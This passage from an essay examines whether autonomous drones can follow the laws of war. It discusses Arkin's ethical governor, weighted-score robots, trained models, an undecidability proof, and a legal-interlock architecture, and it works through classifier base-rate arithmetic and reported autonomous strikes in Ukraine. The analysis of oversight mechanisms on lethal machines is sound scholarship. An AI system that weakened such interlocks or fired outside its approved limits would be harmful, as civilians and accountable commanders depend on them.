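4. It looks for an order that requires the attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. If there is none, the drone holds its fire even though nothing forbids the strike.
5. It takes the most effective weapon on board and searches for the release point that would do the least harm around the target. If the harm would still be too great for a target of that importance, it tries a weaker weapon.
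6. If it finds an acceptable combination, it lets the strike go ahead. Otherwise it suppresses the command and reports the reason, so that the operator or the planning software can try something else.

It is sensible to check the prohibitions before estimating harms and benefits, because a target's value then cannot justify an exception to them. The principle of distinction between civilians and combatants is supposed to work the same way.

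Arkin's team tested the governor in simulation. In one scenario, a drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, inside the zone where it may attack. The control software orders a strike and the governor blocks it, because the rules protect cultural property and the team had classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy has stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor finds a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi. The team made up the figures for acceptable harm used in the demonstration.

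Such a code works literally, as the funeral shows. The governor blocked an attack on the soldiers because of where they stood, not because they were burying someone. It repeats its checks with fresh information for each new command, so the landmark rule would have stopped protecting the same soldiers once they had walked far enough from the cemetery. Attacking them then may well be lawful, since they are combatants, but a human pilot who had held fire out of respect for the dead might have continued to do so.

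A rule-based code is easy to inspect. Each of the governor's rules has a plain-language description next to its logical formula, so an officer can read what the drone may not do. Officers can switch mission-specific rules on and off, but changing the rules that encode the law of war requires two-key permission.

Nallur (2020) points out in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* that designers must decide in advance which rules to include, and that a system built this way struggles with situations they didn't anticipate. For example, a ban on bombing hospitals will not protect a school that doctors turned into a hospital that morning unless someone has updated the map. Nallur also doubts that any known governor can make the inferences needed to judge proportionality. Arkin's governor did assess proportionality, but only because people had already filled in a table of how much harm each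 class of target could justify.

The demonstrations also left out the hardest part of the job, which is telling targets apart accurately in the confusion of war. Arkin and his colleagues called it "a major assumption" that a weapon could do this, and Dennis and Fisher note that the scenarios supplied the governor with the relevant facts from the start. The simulations therefore showed that software can apply rules to correct facts, which is useful, but they did not test whether a drone can find those facts out. In the original 117-page report, extracted in Schneier on Security's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008), Arkin described the first steps as "very preliminary and subject to major revision".

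Engineers are still developing rule-based codes. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a method for civilian machines in which engineers write social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules in a formal notation. Separate software enforces them while the machine runs, and the engineers can change the rules easily. As in Arkin's design, the rules are kept outside the part of the machine that makes the plans.

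### A score that adds up considerations

A score can rank several actions, whereas a rule can only allow or forbid each one. The software predicts the consequences of each available action, multiplies each consequence by a weight, adds up the results and picks the action with the highest total. Omand has something like this in mind when he writes of "weighted utility frameworks".

Alan Winfield and his colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built small robots that work this way. As Dennis and Fisher describe it, the robot quickly simulates each action it could take, including where nearby people and robots will probably move. It scores each outcome by how close people come to danger, how close the robot itself comes to danger, and how close it gets to its goal. The robot can leave its task to head off someone who is walking into danger. Arkin's governor cannot do this, since it only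 vetoes or adjusts strikes that other software has proposed. Scoring suits Omand's purposes better because it can directly compare the alternatives his questions raise, such as waiting or achieving the objective in a less harmful way.

The moral code in such a system may be just a short list of numbers in a settings file, which anyone with access can read and change in seconds. This makes Omand's idea of weights set by commanders plausible, but it also makes the code fragile. Nallur warns that in a later version of the Bristol robot, a small change to the program, even a typing error, could reverse the robot's priorities. A missing minus sign, for instance, could make the robot seek to harm people instead of avoiding it.

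The effect of a weight also depends on the quantity it multiplies. If a supplier updated the software that estimates military advantage to report on a scale of 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, military advantage would count ten times as much against civilian harm. An auditor would still find the weights exactly as the commander left them.

The formula cannot account for factors its designers left out, even when a situation they did not foresee makes those factors important. If it counts expected deaths in the blast but not damage to the water supply, it would rate an attack on a pumping station as almost harmless, however many people drank the water. A plain sum also has no constraints unless engineers add them, which they can do by first ruling out prohibited actions and then scoring only the rest, roughly as Arkin's governor does. This combination fits the law better than a score alone, because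 distinction is a constraint while proportionality requires a comparison.

### A model that learns its values

The remaining option is to train the model to decide well. Developers can show it many situations together with the decisions that experts approved, or let it act in simulations and reward good choices. They can also write principles in ordinary language and train the model until its answers fit them. Each method adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, of which a large language model has billions. Whatever values the model has after training are spread across these parameters, so there is no line of code about hospitals and no single number for how much a civilian life counts.

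Engineers commonly call the parameters of a trained model its "weights", but these are not weights in Omand's sense. An auditor could have a complete copy of them and still not know how the model would weigh a delay against a risk to bystanders.

Written principles help less than they seem to, because although anyone can read them, editing them doesn't change the drone's behaviour until the developers retrain the model. A commander could instead give a large language model the day's rules of engagement as written instructions, as officers brief soldiers, and change them in minutes. How faithfully the model follows those instructions would still depend on its training. In practice, only the developers can change the model's underlying values, and retraining it to fix one fault may change its behaviour in other situations.

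Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, argues that ethical decisions often depend on sorting things into the right category, and that people find it increasingly hard to understand how deep learning software arrives at its categories. Without that understanding, Spiegel argues, it is extremely difficult to ensure that the decisions are sound and lawful. Researchers have since become better at examining the insides of trained models, but a military lawyer still could not inspect a model and read its rule for treating ambulances.

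The advantage of training is flexibility. A trained model might recognise the school that became a hospital this morning from the stretchers and the queue of wounded people, even though nobody wrote a rule for it. It might also rely on an irrelevant detail, such as vehicle colour, that happened to distinguish civilians from soldiers in its training pictures. Its answer may look equally confident in both cases. Nallur adds that the designer of a system that learns from rewards still has to define the reward in terms of things the system can observe. For example, if a drone's reward depends on the casualties its camera can see, it will learn nothing about people under the rubble.

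Learned values can be readable, however. Dennis and Fisher describe GenEth, a system that learned a principle for choosing between actions from the judgements of professional ethicists. People scored each action on a few features, such as harm and respect for the patient's autonomy, and the software worked out which differences in score should settle the choice. It might learn, for example, that a large loss of privacy matters more than a slight loss of safety. GenEth can show which comparison decided a case. Its developers later used it to run a simulated care robot that had six possible actions, including recharging itself and reminding a patient to take medicine. The principle stayed readable because people chose a few features in advance and decided how to score them. Doing the same for a battle would be much harder, but a version of GenEth is probably closer to what Omand wants than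 a large language model.

Buyers can test how a weapon behaves even if nobody can read its values. Arkin has since moved in this direction. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, comes from work for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It proposes grading a weapon partly by running it through many simulated variants of a mission, and it reuses the convoy, the hospital and the taxi. A grade of 0 means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers mark improvements on that. Added letters would mark conduct beyond what the law requires, such as taking extra trouble to spare civilians. Such a grade could be useful for a trained model, but that depends on whether the simulated missions resemble the real ones.

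### Which kind of weights Omand means

Omand's Engelsberg Ideas essay moves between the trained model and the scoring formula because he does not separate training an AI from assigning it weights. In one passage, human commanders assigned the weights. A paragraph later, he refers to "the weights it [the machine] assigns to competing considerations" and says that people have encoded their moral reasoning in advance "through training", which implies that the machine learned its weights.

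Only the scoring formula has the properties Omand describes. He says that advanced AI can make the weights "explicit, logged and auditable", and he would hold responsible the commander who set them. If the values came from training, the commander didn't set any weights, and there may be no list of them to log. A trained model could print weights next to each decision, but there is no guarantee that those weights produced it. Omand also wants the weights to be both "adaptive" and "human-controlled". They can be both if a commander adapts them between missions, but if the machine adapts them during a mission, they are no longer the weights the commander chose.

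The essay can be read as describing a system with two parts, which would remove most of the difficulty. Trained models could estimate the facts, such as how many civilians are in a building and whether the strike would destroy the gun beside it. A separate formula could then apply the commander's weights to the estimates. Commanders would have numbers to set, and the log would record them. Investigators could not learn from the log why the model estimated three civilians rather than thirty, but they would at least know that the estimate was the problem.

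This version complicates Omand's account of why he changed his mind, because software could already apply weights in 2014, the year of his commission. That year, Winfield's team published work on a robot that chose its actions by a weighted sum. The generative AI that Omand credits for his change of mind would either improve the estimates that go into the formula or replace the formula with a trained model and lose the explicit weights. His case for change is therefore strongest as a claim that machines have become better at recognising things and predicting consequences. Tests can settle that claim without anyone deciding whether a machine can reason morally.

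### What a logical proof rules out

A buyer might want more than test results and ask for software that can check any weapon's program and report whether the weapon will ever do something forbidden. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) contains a proof which implies that no such software can be right about every program.

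Englert and colleagues imagine an engineer with a criminal past who delivers new control software for a set of railway points, along with its full source code. A robot guard must detain her if the software could ever send a train down a track where people are working, and release her otherwise. There is a right answer, the robot has all the information, and nothing depends on chance, but Englert and colleagues prove that no algorithm can get the answer right for every piece of software she might deliver.

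They start from Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell for every other program whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a contrary program that takes the text of any program and uses the predictor to find out whether that program stops when it receives its own text as input. The contrary program then runs for ever if the prediction is that the program stops, and stops if the prediction is that it runs for ever. When the contrary program receives its own text, it does the opposite of the prediction about itself, so a predictor that is always right cannot exist.

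The same limit applies to detecting dangerous software. Railway software can be written to measure the length of the incoming signal and run any chosen program for that many steps. If the program stops within those steps, the software sends the train towards the workers. Otherwise it does nothing harmful. The railway software always finishes quickly, but some signal will trigger the disaster if, and only if, the chosen program would eventually stop. Anyone who could always spot dangerous railway software could therefore always tell whether a program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

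Englert and colleagues give a military version in which drones land on self-driving vehicles, inspect their software for sabotage, and must use deadly force only if they find it. They also suggest applying the result to the robot's own program, which is the case that matters for Omand's proposal. Applying it this way means replacing the line that misdirects the train with one that fires on a civilian.

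The proof is sound, but it weakens Omand's proposal much less than it may seem to. It concerns a single inspector that has to be right about every possible program, and many individual programs are easy to judge. For example, a drone whose software contains no command to fire will not fire. Englert and colleagues accept that some cases are decidable and that the undecidable ones may be rare and artificial. The construction also needs signals of unlimited length, whereas a real drone has limited memory and flight time. In principle someone could check everything it might do, though in practice there would usually be far too many possibilities to check one by one.

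A buyer can also refuse software that is hard to judge. Englert and colleagues recommend requiring manufacturers to supply a precise specification and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets it. An army that insisted on this would reject some harmless programs because nobody had managed to prove them safe, but the burden of proof would fall on the seller.

Dennis and Fisher report a small success with ETHAN, a program that chooses between emergency plans for unmanned aircraft. Each plan is labelled with any principles it would break, such as the rule against colliding with people. ETHAN's developers used model checking, which works through every state a simplified model of the system can reach. They proved that ETHAN would choose a plan that broke a principle only when every other available plan was worse. The proof covers how ETHAN chooses, but not whether the labels are accurate.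 Nallur objects that the method assumes the designers have foreseen the context, which they cannot count on doing in an open environment.

Such proofs work best for short, explicit rules. An engineer can specify that a drone must never release a weapon below a certain altitude and prove that the software follows that rule. To prove that a trained model will never attack a civilian, someone would first have to define a civilian in terms of camera images, and nobody knows how to do that.

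The railway story has an earlier variant that is more relevant to war than the proof. A guard sees a criminal trying to switch the points towards the workers and shoots her, not knowing that rust has jammed the mechanism and the workers are safe. The guard had sound principles but lacked information, and a person can make that mistake as easily as a machine. Englert and colleagues want autonomous weapons banned. They also worry that governments will misuse the theorem to pass off a war crime as a provably unavoidable exception, although the theorem doesn't show that any particular strike was unavoidable.

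### Rules of engagement as software

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a plan for rule-based control called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. It is meant for AI systems in general, including payment software, company chatbots and military drones. The military version begins with a public register that ties each system to the state's defence organisation, along with a record of the officer accountable for it.

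A planner then writes the mission plan as an ordinary operation order and pairs paragraphs of it with executable clauses. Each clause states a condition, what the system may or may not do if the condition holds, and whom it must notify. One clause might forbid any attack outside a given valley or after six in the evening. The rules of engagement and the commander's intent go through the same process. When the officer approves the plan, a cryptographic signature fixes the text and records who set the limits.

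The central component is the legal interlock, which is software or, in a physical machine such as a drone, a dedicated chip. It checks each proposed action against the clauses before the system can carry it out, then allows it, denies it, escalates it to a named person, or forwards it to a central computer that has more information. A trained model may assist by stopping an action that the clauses would allow, but it can never release one that they forbid.

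This design is recognisably based on Arkin's governor, with better documentation and tighter security. It also deals more fully with lost communications. The drone carries its clauses on board and is authorised to act only within the area, time and type of target that the commander approved. In the worked example, a search-and-rescue drone flies in the mountains, where the designers expect the radio link to drop. When it does, the drone's chip keeps blocking manoeuvres outside the plan, and any cancellation of the mission takes effect when the link returns. Blycha and colleagues have left the application to lethal autonomous weapons for a later paper.

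For some classes of attack, they propose joint approval. The system needs a cryptographic credential to fire, and designated officers, perhaps a commander and a legal adviser, each control an interlock that holds a share of it. Each interlock releases its share only if its own check allows the attack. The weapon can fire only when enough shares are combined, so one hacked component cannot authorise force alone.

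Joint approval fits badly with Omand's argument from speed. If the officers examine each attack themselves, approval takes at least as long as the ordinary human decision he says there is no time for. If their interlocks approve automatically, the process is fast, but the second approval comes from another program applying the clauses. This would protect well against sabotage but poorly against a mistake both programs share. The scheme is probably most useful for slow, planned attacks, where there is time for human approval anyway.

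Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that their system is only as good as the drafting of its clauses, and that poor drafting can do more harm than it prevents. They also acknowledge that they have not yet written the formal specification needed to prove their claims about what the design prevents, and that their simulations are still running. As evidence that fixed rules can control a trained model from outside, they cite work by Kereopa-Yorke and Praino at Flinders University, who found that a layer of rules improved all four leading AI models they tested, across about 12,600 scored responses. But that system gave advice to public servants one question at a time, and the two researchers excluded systems that act by themselves from their recommendations.

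The plan's most important limitation is that it leaves judgements of distinction and proportionality under the law of targeting to the commander and the legal officer. A trained model may inform these judgements but may not make them. Omand, however, wants the machine to make them when there is no time for a person to do so. The architecture could enforce the outer limits of his moral code, such as where and when a drone may attack, but it would not weigh civilian harm.

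The interlock also depends on correct facts, like every other design. Blycha and colleagues would have it reject any intelligence whose origin or integrity it cannot verify. That should stop an enemy from slipping a false entry into the target list, but a genuine file can still be wrong. The strike on the Iranian school allegedly relied on outdated data, which can still carry a valid signature. A clause rejecting any target file that nobody has rechecked in the past month might have saved the school. Somebody would still have to do the rechecking properly, because even an interlock with a flawless ban on attacking schools will allow the strike if the file lists the building as a barracks.

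## Telling soldiers from civilians

A drone must be able to identify civilians to follow a rule against attacking them, even if the rule is simple to write and an onboard chip can enforce it without fail. This was one of the two tasks that Omand's commission thought impossible in 2014. It is difficult because the law does not define civilians by how they look.

### Whom the law allows forces to attack

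In *Distinction and Loss of Civilian Protection in International Armed Conflicts*, Dinstein considers no principle of the law of war more critical than distinction. Article 48 of Additional Protocol I sets out the basic rule, which requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives.

In its 2009 guidance on civilians who join in fighting, the International Committee of the Red Cross says that everyone in a war between states is a civilian except members of the armed forces and inhabitants who spontaneously take up arms against an invader. Soldiers are lawful targets at almost any time, including when they are cooking or asleep. The main exceptions are military medics and chaplains, whom the enemy may not attack unless they commit hostile acts outside their role. In a civil war, members of a rebel group are lawful targets too, but only those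 whose continuous function is to fight, so the group's accountant, for example, is usually still a civilian.

Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC's guidance has three tests for this, and an act must meet all of them:

- The act is likely to harm one side's military operations or capacity, or else to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects from attack.
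- It causes that harm directly, or forms an integral part of a coordinated operation that does.
- Its specific purpose is to cause that harm in support of one side and to the detriment of another.

A villager who lays a mine for an army passes all three tests. A worker in the factory that made the mine fails the second, and a man who shoots a soldier in a quarrel over money fails the third.

In the ICRC's view, a civilian who takes part in the fighting loses protection while preparing the act, travelling to the place, carrying it out and returning. A farmer who fires mortars one night is therefore a lawful target on the way home but not the next morning, although the police may still arrest him. A rebel with a continuous fighting role remains a lawful target between operations. The ICRC's guidance is not binding, and some military lawyers think it treats part-time fighters too generously.

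Soldiers can also gain protection. Article 41 of the protocol forbids attacks on anyone who is in the enemy's power, who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or who is defenceless because of wounds or sickness. Lawyers call such people *hors de combat*, out of the fight. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. So even if a drone recognised every enemy uniform, an attack on a soldier with raised hands or one lying unconscious would still be unlawful.

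Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, attackers who are unsure whether a person is a civilian must presume that the person is one. The ICRC applies the same presumption when there is doubt about whether a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting. The protocol does not specify how much doubt triggers the presumption. When Britain ratified it in 1998, it declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information, and that it does not override the commander's duty to protect the troops.

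That last reservation is much weaker when the attacker is a drone with nobody on board. The international lawyer Emma Breeze (2023), in *Written evidence submitted to UK Parliament Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee*, suggested "sacrificial directives", under which an automated defence would, in cases of doubt, risk its own destruction rather than a human life. Few armies would give a soldier that order. This supports Omand's side of the argument, since a machine can be programmed to accept the risk, provided it can detect when a case is doubtful.

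### Recognising a rifle and judging a person

Image-recognition software can often tell whether a man is holding a rifle or a spade. But whether a drone may lawfully attack him depends on who he is, what he is doing and for which side. An unarmed soldier asleep in a barn is a lawful target, while a shepherd carrying a rifle against wolves or a military medic carrying one to defend patients is not.

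For some targets, such as the tanks Müller and Simpson discuss, recognising the object is nearly enough to establish that a drone may attack it, though the crew may be climbing out with their hands up. Recognition helps least where fighters wear ordinary clothes. In its guidance, the ICRC mentions people who farm by day and fight by night. An enemy who learns which details make a drone hold fire will also copy them. People have killed by feigning civilian status even though it is a war crime.

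Watching people over time helps to tell soldiers from civilians. Software that follows someone for ten minutes might record him carrying shells to a mortar, and current AI models can describe such a scene in words, which software could not do reliably in 2014. This is the best evidence for Omand's view that the technology has changed enough to reopen the question. But a model learns from correctly labelled examples, and these are scarce for legal status. Anyone can label a rifle in a picture by looking at it, but to label a man digging beside a road as a mine-layer or a plumber, someone has to find out which he was, and armies often don't, especially after they have killed him.

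Breeze describes a strike in Afghanistan's Takhar province in 2010 that went wrong in this way. Analysts were tracking mobile phones linked to the Taliban and another armed group. They came to believe that a Taliban official named Mohammed Amin had acquired one of the SIM cards and was calling himself Zabet Amanullah. The coalition then attacked a convoy in which a man whose real name was Zabet Amanullah was carrying the phone. He was travelling with a parliamentary candidate's campaign. A district governor reported ten deaths. The coalition remained certain it had hit the right man. According to Breeze, everyone who investigated the strike and knew those involved concluded that somebody had mistaken two people for one.

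The tracking equipment had found the correct phone, so a drone that identified it even more precisely would still have killed Amanullah. He had led a prominent public life, which Breeze thinks a simple internet search could have confirmed. People made the decision to attack, so the case doesn't show that humans are good at telling soldiers from civilians.

### How a good classifier can be wrong about most of its targets

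Suppose a drone's camera surveys 1,000 people in a town, 20 of them combatants. The drone's classifier, software that labels each person a combatant or a civilian, correctly labels 95% of each group. It flags 19 of the 20 combatants as combatants, but also 49 of the 980 civilians. Only 19 of the 68 people it flags, or about 28%, are lawful targets. A drone that attacked everyone it flagged would hit more than two civilians for every combatant.

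The classifier is working as advertised. Civilians outnumber combatants by 49 to 1, so a small rate of error among the civilians produces more flags than a high rate of success among the combatants. If *p* is the share of combatants in the crowd and *a* is the classifier's accuracy for each group, then:

share of flags that are correct = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*))

With the accuracy still at 95%, the answer changes greatly with the share of combatants:

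| Combatants per 1,000 people | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 20 | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 900 | 855 | 5 | 99% |

The same software could therefore be fairly dependable along a trench line that civilians have fled and very unreliable in a market. This supports Omand's remark in Engelsberg Ideas that the sea is an ethically less challenging environment than complex fighting on land. Far from the shipping lanes, a large share of the fast craft approaching a warship in wartime may be hostile. Ships are also easier to classify than people because their hulls and radar signals differ.

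But the advantage comes from the mix of targets, which is unfavorable in some waters. Omand places his warship in the Strait of Hormuz, where tankers, fishing boats and airliners normally far outnumber attackers. The mix was even worse for the Patriot crews of 2003, because almost all the aircraft overhead were friendly.

Even if better software made the classifier in the town right 99% of the time about each group, a third of the people it flagged would still be civilians. For 95% of its flags to be correct while it still found 19 combatants, it could flag only one civilian. It would therefore have to classify 99.9% of civilians correctly.

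Checking each flagged person again could help more. If the second check's errors were independent of the first's, about 88% of the people the drone flagged twice would be combatants. But the errors probably wouldn't be independent, because a walking stick that resembles a rifle from above will still resemble one a moment later. A different kind of evidence, such as military radio signals from the same spot, would be more useful than another picture.

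A soldier with the same accuracy would do no better with the same crowd. But soldiers seldom assess a whole town one person at a time. They usually start with a reason for suspicion, such as a shot from a particular window, so the people they assess are much more likely to be combatants. A commander can give a drone a similar advantage by confining it to an area that few civilians enter.

A screen that displays "95%" beside a person may lead the operator to think there is a 95% chance that the person is a combatant. In the town the chance is 28%, which leaves too much doubt for an attack under any sensible reading of the presumption of civilian status. The certainty threshold in Arkin's ethical governor is a safeguard only if the certainty figure accounts for how many civilians are nearby.

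Reported error rates also need careful reading. Rebecca Gordon's essay *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026), citing +972 Magazine, describes an Israeli system called Lavender that assessed most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and listed over 37,000 as suspected militants. The army reportedly approved it after a check of a random sample found errors in 10% of cases. If this means that 10% of the people on the list did not belong there, about 3,700 people were wrongly listed. It can't mean that Lavender wrongly flagged 10% of all civilians, because that would have put more than 200,000 people on the list. The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify militants. Lavender, as +972 described it, produced names for people to act on, so it was not an autonomous weapon.

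### Ten drones near Bakhmut

Around mid-2024, Ukrainian forces reportedly tested ten autonomous quadcopters against Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. New Scientist made the test public on 10 June 2026, a week after Omand's talk, in an interview with the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the drones cut their communications link, used onboard AI to search for targets, and attacked without human input.

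People chose the area and switched the drones to what they called "Terminator mode". The software then chose whom and what to hit there. In the interview quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, Kokhanovskyy said that there was no video link and that "everything it sees will be killed". The Ukrainians later sent piloted drones to inspect the area and concluded that the test had destroyed "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

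Nearly all of this depends on the account of one man, who works in the industry that sells such drones. Ukraine's government has not confirmed it. Officially, Ukraine does not let AI choose human targets in the final stage of an attack. However, Tom's Hardware reports that officials at the same press event said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. These also may not have been the first such deaths. In 2021, a UN panel reported that autonomous drones had hunted fighters in Libya, but it did not establish that the drones had killed anyone on their own.

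If Kokhanovskyy's description is accurate, the software did not distinguish soldiers from civilians. It recognised people and trucks, and the Ukrainians relied on their choice of area to ensure that these were Russian. This was less reckless than it sounds, because nearly everyone on that part of the front was a soldier. But a few residents had stayed in Chasiv Yar, and the choice of area did not protect soldiers who were wounded or surrendering.

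In May 2023, near Bakhmut, a Russian soldier signalled to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to surrender. The crew saw him on their screen, dropped him a note and guided him to Ukrainian lines. Nobody watched the ten drones in the 2024 test, so nobody knows what the dead soldiers were doing when the drones attacked, or whether they were trying to surrender.

### A filling station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a filling station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The news agency RBC-Ukraine reported two dead and nine wounded that day, and the death toll later rose to three. The Insider names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

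In August the New York Times reported that the drone which killed them had been flying without human control. According to Meduza's summary of the investigation, *NYT: A fully autonomous Russian AI drone...* (2026), an operator sends this type of drone, a Molniya, towards a chosen place such as a filling station. The drone navigates by comparing the ground with stored images. Near the end of the flight, its software picks the exact point of attack by recognising objects it has learned from training pictures. In this case it was reportedly looking for propane tanks.

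The Insider reports that the drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded. Moffett (2026) writes in *Faster, not wiser* that the three victims were running for shelter.

The evidence for autonomy is fairly strong, though mostly from Ukrainian sources. Investigators found no antenna for an operator's signals in the wreckage, and none of the roughly six drones in the group was transmitting. They found a small Nvidia computer on board, sold for robotics, with its data unencrypted. Ukrainian experts said it held terrain images and code showing what kinds of object the drone was meant to attack. Reporters saw the remains of two similar drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own. The article does not mention the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

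It is also uncertain how routine such attacks had become. Ukrainian officials described tests that began in May, but three days before the strike, Zakharchenko (2026) had already reported mass deployment in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says Ukraine is running its own trials of target-selecting AI in occupied Crimea, though nobody has reported deaths from them.

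Commentators disagree slightly about what the humans had decided. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". According to Meduza, they also chose the particular filling station. This matters legally because, under the protocol, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A station that fuels army lorries might qualify and one that serves commuters would not, but a propane tank looks the same at both.

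Moffett argues that treating all fuel canisters as targets is probably a war crime. The argument is persuasive for a drone sent to find fuel tanks anywhere in a city. But if people chose this station beforehand, whether the attack was lawful depends mainly on what they knew about the station. None of these accounts gives a military reason for choosing it.

The immediate cause of the three deaths was apparently a navigation failure. The drone did not mistake the people for soldiers, and none of the accounts suggests that its software looked for people at all. If the drone had navigated correctly, it would have hit a propane tank beside people running for shelter, perhaps with a worse result. Omand's moral code would have required the drone to find evidence that the station served the Russian army's opponents and to detect who was standing nearby, but Russia seems to have built it without the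 ability to do either.

### Whether the law requires a machine that can judge

Chris Cole of Drone Wars UK, quoted by Glenton, thinks better software would not solve the problem, because AI is "simply not capable of making a judgment".

Cole makes two claims. The first, that AI can't tell civilians from combatants, is about performance and is too sweeping. Software can tell a tank from a tractor, and tests can measure how often it tells a soldier from a farmer. The second is that even a program that always gave the right answer would only be processing data.

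One reply is that the law of targeting requires reasonable conduct, not any particular kind of mind. Breeze explains that the duty to do "everything feasible" to verify a target covers only the precautions that are practically possible in the circumstances, and does not guarantee that the intelligence will be accurate. A commander who takes proper care but makes an honest mistake has not broken the rule. Gunners can lawfully use artillery shells, which cannot judge anything. Similarly, if a commander had good evidence that a drone would hit only combatants in a certain valley, it could be reasonable to launch it even though the drone understands nothing.

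I think this reply succeeds against the claim that distinction is legally impossible without a judging machine.

But it gives Omand less than he needs, because the duty to take care falls on people, and a commander can't meet it by pointing to a classifier's accuracy. Anyone who knew that only 28% of the flags in the town were correct could not reasonably let a drone attack everyone it flagged. Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that nobody can fully predict what a machine-learning system will do. The law doesn't require full prediction for any weapon, but the commander needs to know roughly how often the drone errs in conditions like the planned attack's.

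Technology also changes which precautions are feasible. Breeze argues that the duty is arguably more demanding than it used to be, because states must use all the information available to them. If an army has a working video link and enough time to look, looking may be a feasible precaution, and the army would need to justify leaving the choice to software. Queen Mary University of London goes further, holding that distinction and precautions require human judgement. The 1977 protocol does not contain the phrase "human judgement", but its drafters had little reason to imagine anyone but a person deciding on an attack.

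Even after launch, forces must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that a targeted person is out of the fight. Machines might sometimes do this better than people. Breeze cites a NATO aircrew that mistakenly bombed a passenger train on a bridge at Grdelica, in Serbia, during the Kosovo war. Breeze suggests that an automated system could perhaps have saved the train if it had been able to recognise that it had to stop and had the authority to do so.

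Once a drone loses its link to its operator, only its software can detect a reason to stop. A commander whose drones cannot detect surrender could still use them lawfully against an unmanned radar station or an empty ammunition lorry. Using them against infantry would be much harder to defend, since any soldier they find may be wounded or trying to surrender.

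## Weighing civilian deaths against military advantage

Suppose a drone has correctly identified everyone in view. A mortar crew is firing from a courtyard, and a family is sheltering in the house next door. The crew is a lawful target and the family is not, but a warhead big enough to destroy the mortar may kill the family too. Better recognition can't settle whether to attack. Omand's second premise is that this choice is a weighted trade-off like those already in the laws of war, and that a machine can therefore work it out once a commander has supplied the weights.

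### What Articles 51 and 57 require

Under the rule of proportionality in Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, an attacker must weigh civilian injuries and wrecked homes, as well as deaths, against the military advantage.

Article 57 repeats the rule and places it among several duties for "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective
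- choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it
- refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive
- cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive
- give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it
- choose the target that endangers civilians least, if several offer a similar military advantage

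An attack can pass the proportionality test and still be unlawful. In a report on an expert meeting about proportionality, the ICRC says incidental harm can be lawful only if the attacker took all feasible precautions and did not expect excessive harm. Suppose two deaths in the house would be proportionate to destroying the mortar, but the drone also carries a smaller warhead that would destroy it and probably kill nobody. The attacker must then use the smaller warhead. A program that fired as soon as the benefit outweighed the harm would break the law.

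Precautions can also change the figures that go into the comparison. During the war against the Islamic State group (ISIS), American planners dropped leaflets to warn the drivers of tankers carrying illicit oil, according to Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016). However good its weights are, a drone that can only strike or hold fire cannot choose a precaution like this unless someone adds it to the drone's options.

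The rule of proportionality binds more countries than the protocol does. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* notes that Britain is a party to the protocol and the United States is not. But Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, in their study of customary law, find that states accept proportionality as binding in civil wars as well as wars between states. The rule also covers defensive fire, because the protocol defines attacks as acts of violence "in offence or in defence". For operations at sea or in the air, Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions", in line with the other rules that apply there.

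None of these texts defines "excessive". In 2000 a committee reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor at the ICTY, the UN's war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. As easy examples, it said that an army may not bomb a refugee camp whose only military significance is that people there knit socks for soldiers, but may bomb an ammunition dump even if a farmer is ploughing nearby. For the cases in between, the committee suggested relying on the judgement of a "reasonable military commander". It thought such commanders would agree in many cases that the harm was clearly disproportionate, though they would disagree about close ones.

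This standard helps Omand because a machine would only have to stay within the range of deaths that reasonable commanders accept, not find the one correct number. But the limits of that range are hard to find. Wright, who attended a US Army law course in 2007 before deploying to Iraq, asked a panel whether there was any consensus on what "excessive" meant. The panelists, an Israeli military planner, an ICRC adviser and an American commentator, gave answers ranging from damage that would "shock the conscience" to damage that was merely unreasonable.

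### Omand's principles compared with the rules

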